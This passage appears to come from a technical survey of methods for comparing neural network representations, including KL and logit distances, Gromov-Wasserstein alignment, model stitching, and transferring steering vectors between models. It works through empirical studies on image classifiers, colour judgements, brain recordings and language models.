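As the spokes get longer, both classifiers assign a probability close to 1 to the same label for each image, so the KL divergence approaches zero. The hidden states do not move in the third step, and for a suitable shuffle no linear map takes one arrangement to the other.

In a simulation, lengthening the spokes from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.887 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of vectors are linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

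The KL divergence between two classifiers' outputs can be small even when their representations differ, because it gives very little weight to unlikely answers. Suppose one classifier gives "ship" a logit 20 below that of the correct label "truck", and the other gives it one 30 below. Both probabilities are tiny, so the disagreement adds only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ to the KL divergence. But the logits differ by 10, which can reflect a large difference in where the two classifiers place trucks relative to ships.

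Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional hidden states. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one training run, but between cars and horses in another. The two classifiers had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

This shows that equally good classifiers can arrange their classes differently. It is weaker evidence about classifiers with nearly identical outputs, since the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1, higher than any value in the simulation. Two coordinates also force ten classes into something like a ring, where each has only two neighbours. A model with thousands of coordinates has much more room to arrange them, and trained models may not learn the arrangements constructed in the proof. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks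 learned more similar hidden states.

### A distance that restores the guarantee

Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between models, the log-likelihood variance distance. It compares how the answers' log-probabilities vary across inputs and, for each input, across answers, so unlikely answers count too. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two sets of representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2mε.

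The bound is useful only if ε is below 1/(2m), where m is the number of coordinates. With two coordinates the limit is 0.25, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were about 1.55 apart. With 4,096 coordinates, the limit would be about 0.00012.

A simpler distance appears in a follow-up paper, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. Let u(x) be the list of logits for input x after subtracting their mean, and let u′(x) be the list from the second model. The logit distance d between the models is given by

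d² = average over inputs of |u(x) − u′(x)|².

The mean canonical correlation between the models' hidden states is then at least 1 − d²/(mμ), where μ is the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of the m main directions in which they vary. A small logit distance d therefore guarantees that the hidden states are nearly linearly related, unless μ is also very small.

KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if neither model considers any answer too unlikely. If every probability is at least τ, with τ below 1/3, then

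d² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL divergence.

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.0001 would guarantee only that d² is below about 2,300. Real language models give many tokens far lower probabilities, which makes the bound even weaker.

The follow-up paper tests the difference by distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The teachers classified pictures of birds into 33 classes and had also learned 33 attributes, such as crest colour. The students had the same design and learned from the teachers' class outputs. The researchers then tried to read the attributes from the students' hidden states with a linear classifier.

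| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Judged only by the classes, all three students were good copies of the teacher. However, the attributes were almost absent from the hidden states of the student trained on KL divergence. Guessing the attributes would score 0.03.

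However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of unlikely answers. On this dataset, the students trained on logits were closer copies of the teacher by both measures, with a lower KL divergence from it than the student trained to minimise that divergence. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested language models, and they warn that matching the logits of unlikely answers may teach a student the teacher's noise.

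### The stretched axis

The example with "cat", "dog" and "car" showed that stretching a representation can make GW with Euclidean distances prefer the wrong match. A similar example that includes output vectors also lets us compare a model's hidden states with its own outputs. In this example, three inputs p, q and r are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) in a model's last hidden layer, and the model has four possible answers with output vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A second model stretches the first axis of the hidden layer tenfold and shrinks the first coordinate of each output vector tenfold, so all the logits stay the same.

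| Pair | Euclidean distance, original | Euclidean distance, stretched | Distance between logits, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 1 | 10 | 1.41 |
| p and r | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| q and r | 2.24 | 10.20 | 3.16 |

For the true match, the squared differences between the two models' Euclidean distances add up to 81 + 0 + 63.4 = 144.4. Swapping q and r gives 1 + 64 + 63.4 = 128.4. Multiplying each sum by 2/9 gives the GW objective, so the swap has the lower objective here too.

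The same problem arises when we compare the stretched model's hidden states with its own outputs. If we use the distances between logits for the second view, the sum is 123.9 for the true match and 101.3 for the swap. The RSA score is −0.32, compared with exactly 1 in the original model.

A low RSA score between hidden states and answers therefore does not show that the answers depend on something else. In this example, the hidden states determine the answers completely, and the score is negative only because of the axes the model uses to represent them. A similar effect could explain part of the gap between 0.43 and 1 in Schiekiera and colleagues' results, though their experiment cannot show how much.

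A researcher who knows enough pairs can fit the linear map directly, but determining the whole map for a model with 4,096 coordinates requires at least 4,096 pairs.

### Distances built from outputs

Without pairs, one remedy is to define the distance between inputs x and z as the difference between the model's outputs, |u(x) − u(z)|, as in the last column of the table. This distance is the same in both models, so the true match has a GW cost of zero, while swapping q and r raises the GW cost to 0.89.

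For the last layer, this distance is the pullback metric with output differences measured in logits. The logits depend linearly on the hidden state, so straight lines are the shortest paths and the distance can be calculated without Jacobians along a curve.

The remedy also works approximately if the two models' logits are close. By the triangle inequality, the distance between x and z can differ between the models by at most |u(x) − u′(x)| + |u(z) − u′(z)|. Squaring this and averaging over all pairs of inputs shows that the true match has a GW cost of at most 4d², where d is the logit distance between the models. Another match could still have a lower GW cost, especially if the inputs are nearly symmetric.

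The argument depends on both models having the same list of possible answers. Two language models with different vocabularies have different lists of logits, so the distances computed from them may not agree.

A user also has to decide how much unlikely tokens should count. Logit distances give every token the same weight, so thousands of irrelevant tokens could dominate the result. Distances based on probabilities, such as those from the Fisher metric, give unlikely tokens little weight, so they can miss differences among those tokens, as in the earlier case of two prompts that both lead to "Paris".

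If a researcher measures distances between a single model's hidden states by their effect on its output, those distances agree with the output distances by construction. The match between hidden states and outputs will look perfect, but it cannot show how the model arranges its hidden states in any other respect. Output-based distances are more useful for aligning two models.

### GW on colour judgements

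GW can also compare behaviour with behaviour, without using hidden states. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2023) compares how people and language models judge the similarity of 93 colours. The human ratings came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from the colours' hexadecimal codes. For comparison, the researchers computed distances between the colours in RGB and LAB, two standard systems for describing colours by numbers.

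They hid the colour labels and ran an entropic GW solver 500 times, with different random starts and values of ε, then kept the plan with the lowest GW cost. They used the labels only to count how many colours the plan matched to themselves. The table compares each set of distances with the ratings of people with typical colour vision.

| Compared with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched to themselves |
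|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Random guessing would match 1.1% of the colours. GPT-4 and LAB had similar correlations, but GW recovered nearly all the colours for GPT-4 and almost none for LAB. It also recovered more colours for GPT-3.5 than for LAB, although GPT-3.5 had a lower correlation. The correlation over known pairs, like CKA, is therefore a poor predictor of whether GW can find those pairs.

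The result for LAB also shows the limits of theory that treats errors as independent. The threshold that Wu, Xu and Yu proved for random graphs would be a correlation of about 0.44 for 93 items, and LAB's correlation is well above that. But LAB's distances probably differ from human judgements systematically, for example by placing a whole range of hues too close together. Such errors can favour a wrong match much more than random errors would.

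The share of exact matches doesn't measure how serious the errors are. GPT-3.5's plan mostly matched colours to similar colours, whereas LAB's plan matched dissimilar ones. For LAB, the solver may also have stopped at a local minimum.

Kawakita and colleagues point out that their result does not show whether GPT-4 represents colours internally as people do. The circular arrangement that Singh and Chopra found is suggestive, but they found it in open models rather than GPT-4, and by comparison with known labels.

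### GW on clouds of responses

*Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) used GW to compare whole models by their answers. Qiao, Ding and Fan gave 10,000 prompts to 32 models from six families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. They turned each response into a vector with a single text encoder, so each model became a cloud of points. GW was too slow for the full clouds, so they used the responses to 256 of the prompts, with one minus the cosine similarity as the distance.

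Every model answered the same prompts and one encoder produced all the vectors, so the responses were already paired and in a common space. The researchers could therefore also measure the distance between two models' responses to each prompt and average it over the prompts. By this direct measure, 21 of the 32 models had their nearest neighbour in their own family, compared with 14 by GW and about five expected by chance. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.77.

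GW thus kept much of the information about which models behave alike, but lost some by ignoring the pairing. Qiao and colleagues use GW to check their other measures. They work with its total cost, not the transport plan, so their results do not show whether GW matched responses to the same prompt.

The researchers found that models from different families have become more alike over time by all their measures, but they note that this does not show the models' hidden states are converging. The bird classifier trained on KL divergence is a clear example of the difference.

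## Testing whether an alignment preserves function

A low GW cost supports the claim that two views have similar distances. It doesn't show that each item has the right partner or that matched parts have the same effect on a model's output, so each of those claims needs its own test. In the experiment with faces, the distances agreed well, but some runs matched faces to their mirror images. Two latents can also be active on exactly the same inputs and still push the output in opposite directions.

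| Claim | Test | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| The distances agree | GW cost of the computed plan | the cost after destroying the structure of one view |
| The items have the right partners | hide the labels, match, then count | shuffled labels |
| Matched parts have the same effect | pass activations or interventions across the match | a shuffled match, and the second model's own parts |

### Whether the distances agree

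Shuffling the labels of one view can't serve as a control for the cost, because GW ignores labels and the minimum cost stays the same. A better control removes the structure, for example by shuffling the individual distances in one table or by using an untrained copy of the network. The cost between two halves of the data from one view gives a reference for a low cost, because two different views will rarely match better than one view matches itself.

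Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, used the GW cost in this way to compare a language model's hidden states with the brain activity of six people reading 243 sentences. Deleting the model's information about word order raised the cost, so the cost did respond to the loss of information that should matter. Parra also tested three models trained on proteins instead of text, using a different score based on predicting brain activity, and the agreement disappeared. The same control would suit a GW cost. But a plan that matches most sentences wrongly could still pass all these checks.

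### Hiding the labels

Neuroscientists test whether individual items match by aligning two representations of the same items without giving the solver their labels. *Unsupervised Alignment in Neuroscience* introduced GWTune, a toolbox for such experiments developed in Masafumi Oizumi's laboratory at the University of Tokyo. As in the colour experiment, researchers run entropic GW 100 to 500 times with different starts and entropy weights ε, then keep the plan with the lowest GW cost. They use the labels only after choosing the plan. An item counts as correctly matched if its largest entry in the plan is the one for its own counterpart.

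Oizumi Lab's *Toolbox for Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport (GWTune)* uses a program called Optuna to choose promising values of ε based on earlier results. It leaves out the entropy term when choosing between runs because runs with different ε minimise different objectives, whose values can't be compared. It doesn't use the labels to make that choice, so the share of correct matches is a fair test of the plan.

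In *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations*, Takeda, Abe and colleagues (2025) applied this design to recordings from 32 mice shown 118 photographs. They divided the mice at random into two groups of 16, pooled the neurons in each group, and matched the photographs between the groups. The table gives averages over ten such divisions, and chance is 0.85%.

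| Brain areas compared | Correlation of distances | Photographs matched to themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Anteromedial and anterolateral visual areas | 0.77 | 89.4% |
| Lateromedial visual area in both groups | about 0.7 | 47.4% |
| Primary and lateromedial visual areas | 0.53 | 2.2% |
| Visual thalamus in both groups | about 0.4 | 2.8% |
| Hippocampus in both groups | about 0 | 0.8% |

The matching failed despite a seemingly respectable correlation of 0.53. Noise in the primary visual area is unlikely to be the reason, since matching that area to itself across groups succeeded for 93.6% of the photographs.

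Human brain scans gave lower scores. With 515 photographs and two groups of four people, the alignment matched 21% of the photographs to themselves in the primary visual area, against 0.2% by chance. In an area of the temporal lobe, it matched 11% to themselves but 42% to a photograph of the right category, against 18.7% by chance. Takeda and colleagues could not get reliable results for single animals or people, so all these figures describe group averages.

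*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, compared 27 vision models with human similarity judgments of 1,854 everyday objects. Under RSA, networks trained on labelled images and most networks trained on images alone correlated about equally with the human judgments, at around 0.4, and CLIP models correlated slightly more, at about 0.5. GW separated the three groups much more clearly. The best CLIP models matched 20% or more of the objects correctly and the best label-trained models about 10%, while no model trained on images alone did better than chance.

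### Baselines and rival plans

A random one-to-one matching of 1,854 objects has one correct match on average. If a researcher runs the solver 500 times and reports the run with the most correct matches, chance alone will raise that number above one. Takahashi and colleagues allow for this by simulating 500 random matchings and taking the best, which typically has about five correct matches.

This baseline is too easy to beat to support a claim about individual items. As with the groups of attention heads, a plan that recovers only the categories gets one object per category right on average, so 20 categories give about 20 correct matches. The best image-only model in the study matched 1.46% of objects, or 27, when the researchers used the labels to pick its best run. They call this chance level, but it is more than random plans would give. Some knowledge of broad categories could explain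 it. Shuffling the labels only within categories gives a stricter baseline.

The 500 runs also show that the lowest-cost plan is not always the most accurate. For most of the label-trained and CLIP models, that plan matched objects only at chance level, while another of the 500 plans matched about 10% of them, so someone without labels would have kept the chance-level plan. By contrast, *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* found that low-cost plans tended to have high matching rates for GPT-4's colour judgments.

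A researcher should therefore keep all the plans, not just the cheapest:

- Recompute the distances on resampled data to see how much a plan's cost varies by chance.
- Keep every plan whose cost is within that variation of the minimum.
- Report the share of items that have the same partner in all of them.

Items whose partners change between runs should count as unmatched, even if the optimal plan matches them confidently. Agreement among runs is weaker evidence, because random starts can miss a symmetric alternative. Xu and Kanan's search for low-cost matches that move many items far helps find such alternatives, and the margin test can flag distant points with similar lists of distances. These checks don't replace labels, because no known score reliably confirms success from unpaired data alone.

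### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can work with another's activations. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the technique for image networks, and Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, studied it in detail. Let R_A be the part of network A up to some layer, and T_B the part of network B after the corresponding layer. A map S joins them, so the stitched network computes

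F(x) = T_B(S(R_A(x))).

If F is nearly as accurate as B, then the later layers of B can use what A computed.

There are two ways to get S. Direct matching fits S to the two networks' activations on the same inputs, without using the stitched network's output. Task-loss matching trains S to make the stitched network give the right answers, while the rest of the network stays fixed. Csiszárik and colleagues joined pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. Task-loss matching gave nearly full accuracy at most layers of a ResNet-20, and at least 80% of full accuracy at the worst layer. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers but failed badly at others.

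Only direct matching tests an alignment that someone has already computed. A map trained on the task may learn to read the class from A's activations and write whatever B's later layers recognise as that class, even if the rest of the representation differs. To test a transport plan P between the N neurons of A and the N′ neurons of B, a researcher can build S from the plan and leave it untrained. The estimated activation of neuron j in B is

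yⱼ = N′ Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the activation of neuron i in A. The factor N′ makes the weights for each neuron add up to one. If the plan matches inputs instead of neurons, the researcher can fit a linear map to the matched inputs and use that. A map built from a shuffled plan shows what failure looks like, and a task-trained map shows roughly how much accuracy was available.

### Whether similarity scores predict stitching

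*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) reports the largest of these comparisons, with 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. For each pair, it measures how much of the variance in one layer's activations a map from the other could explain, and how accurate the stitched network was. As the explained variance approached 100%, so did the chance that stitching kept at least 95% of the accuracy. CKA and RSA tracked the explained variance closely in the simpler networks (R² of 0.94 and 0.91), so very high scores on them suggest that stitching will preserve accuracy. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) adds theoretical support by deriving a bound on the error after stitching from the alignment of the two similarity tables.

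Low scores were much less informative, since stitching often worked between layers with low similarity. A classifier needs only the information relevant to its classes, so stitching can work even if the two networks differ in everything else.

Stitching also often worked in only one direction. A layer's input can always replace its output, since the layer itself is the map, but the reverse can fail because the output may have lost information that the input contained. Almudévar and Ortega therefore use the lower of the two directions' scores. Their experiments cover only image classifiers, and they never stitch a convolutional network to a fully connected one.

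The theorem that similar representations support the same tasks is exact only for perfect similarity. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance and the answer depends on just one. A map that reproduces only the other 99 explains 99% of the variance but is useless for the task. The experiments suggest that this seldom happens in image classifiers on the classes they learned, but it could easily happen with a rare concept.

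Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself and trained the connecting map to lower CKA while preserving the network's predictions. CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 between separately trained ResNets, and accuracy hardly changed. They also point out that CKA between activations and a rotated copy of them is 1, although most rotations would ruin the stitched network.

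These results are consistent if a high score is evidence that some good map exists, but not that a particular transport plan is that map.

The result also depends on the task. Almudévar and Ortega tested networks trained on 100 classes of images, then grouped the classes into 20 broader ones. Stitching scores were almost always at least as high on the broad classes as on the original ones. A transport plan that passes a coarse test may therefore fail a finer one, just as the distilled bird classifier kept the species but lost the attributes.

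### Carrying interventions across an alignment

In an intervention, a researcher changes a network's activations and measures the effect on the output. A common intervention is to add a steering vector, a direction that makes some answer more likely, to the hidden states. If an alignment preserves function, a steering vector from one model should have the same effect in another model after the alignment maps it to that model's hidden states.

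*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) distinguishes steering vectors from probes, which turn a hidden state into a score. The two must be mapped between models by different rules. In the earlier model that stretches the first axis tenfold, a steering vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), but a probe with weights (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1) to give the same scores. The two rules are the same for a rotation, so the distinction is easy to overlook. The paper fits its maps on neutral text, without labels for the concept under test, so that the maps can't learn the answer.

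Murphy and Brostow (2026) ran a broad set of such transfers in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they averaged over many texts how small changes at one layer affect the word's score, which gives the direction that raises the score most. The dot product of the directions for "dog" and "puppy" predicts how much a push towards "dog" also raises the score of "puppy". Comparing the geometry of these directions therefore compares their effects, at least for small changes.

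The experiment fitted a rotation between two models on some of the words, then used it to map the directions of other words from one model to the other. The table compares the mapped directions with the receiving model's own directions and with those produced by a rotation fitted on shuffled words.

| Receiving model and measure | Carried | Own | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models: correlation with the side effects of the model's own vector | 0.78 | 1 | 0 or below |
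| Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images: names the new object in the altered half | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| ImageNet classifiers: rise in the target class's score relative to other classes | 3.10 | 13.5 | 0.06 |

In the second row, a direction from a language model trained only on text made Qwen3-VL report an elephant when the picture showed a dog. The classifiers in the last row were never trained on text. Their rise of 3.10 multiplies the odds of the target class by about twenty, but it is only 23% of the rise produced by the classifier's own direction. Closely related classes also rose, by about two-thirds as much as the target. The target rose more than all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance, so the transfer identified the right group of classes more reliably than the right class.

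Murphy and Brostow found that self-supervised DINO models resemble language models in their activations, but not in how changes to those activations affect the output of a classifier added on top. When the models were compared by these effects, the nearest-neighbour overlap between DINO and language models was 0.140, lower than the 0.174 for a control with random layers.

In Qwen3-VL, by contrast, the average activations for image patches had no detectable similarity to a language model's activations, yet a map fitted on 512 words still changed the reported object in 41% of tests. With the output-based directions, where the similarity was clear, the reported object changed in 80% of tests. Detectable similarity was therefore not necessary for transfer, although transfer was better with it.

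Other studies also find partial success. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), steering vectors transferred by a rotation scored 5.6 points lower on a measure of faithfulness than vectors computed in the receiving model. Lee and colleagues transferred vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version, and in most cases the effects followed the same trend as those of the original vectors. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) uses the transfer of steering vectors and probes to judge which layers correspond. Its method was clearly the best on all three datasets, but a simple baseline based on relative depth came second, so any claim about matched layers should rest on outperforming that baseline.

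Murphy and Brostow, like Lee and colleagues, fitted their maps to known pairs. Their successes show that a simple map can preserve function between some models. They don't show whether GW would find that map without pairs, but the same intervention could test this.

### Latents matched to categories of answers

Suppose a researcher has 40 latents from a language model's sparse autoencoder and 40 noun categories found by clustering the model's word choices. The distance between two latents reflects how differently they respond to a set of nouns, and the distance between two categories reflects how differently the model chooses words for them. GW uses these distances to propose a match, which pairs one latent with "birds", another with "tools", and so on.

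To test the geometry, the researcher compares the GW cost with the cost after shuffling the distances in one table, and with the cost between two halves of the nouns within each view. If the real cost is no lower than the shuffled cost, the researcher has no reason to trust the transport plan. If it is much lower, the latents and the categories have a similar arrangement, but the researcher can't yet conclude anything about the latent matched to "birds".

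The researcher uses held-back nouns to check which category each latent should match. The correct category is the one whose held-back nouns activate the latent most. A random match gets one of the 40 latents right on average, and five or more about once in 270 tries. If the categories fall into six broad groups, a plan that recovers only the groups gets about six right. If a plan gets 25 right, and every plan of nearly equal cost gets the same 25 right, the researcher could use those latents to detect which category the model is dealing with. The other 15 should stay unmatched.

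The researcher now removes each latent in turn, by subtracting its contribution from the hidden state, and repeats the word-choice task. This gives a 40-by-40 table of how much removing each latent weakens each category. Some latents disturb every category and some categories are easily weakened, so the researcher subtracts the row and column averages. If the entries for the matched pairs are still clearly larger than those for pairs from 1,000 random shuffles of the matching, the matched latents help to produce their categories.

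| Geometry | Items | Effect | What the researcher may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | wrong | none | the two arrangements are similar, but the plan identifies no latent |
| agrees | right | none | the latents indicate the categories, with no evidence that the model uses them to answer |
| agrees | right | specific | changing a latent should change its own category on similar prompts |
| disagrees | right, from known pairs | specific | the latents do matter, and GW needs a different distance to find them |

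In the second row, removing the "birds" latent may change nothing because another latent carries the same information. To test this, the researcher can also increase the "birds" latent on nouns that are not birds. If the model starts to group those nouns with birds, the latent can affect the category, which suggests that another latent compensated when it was removed.
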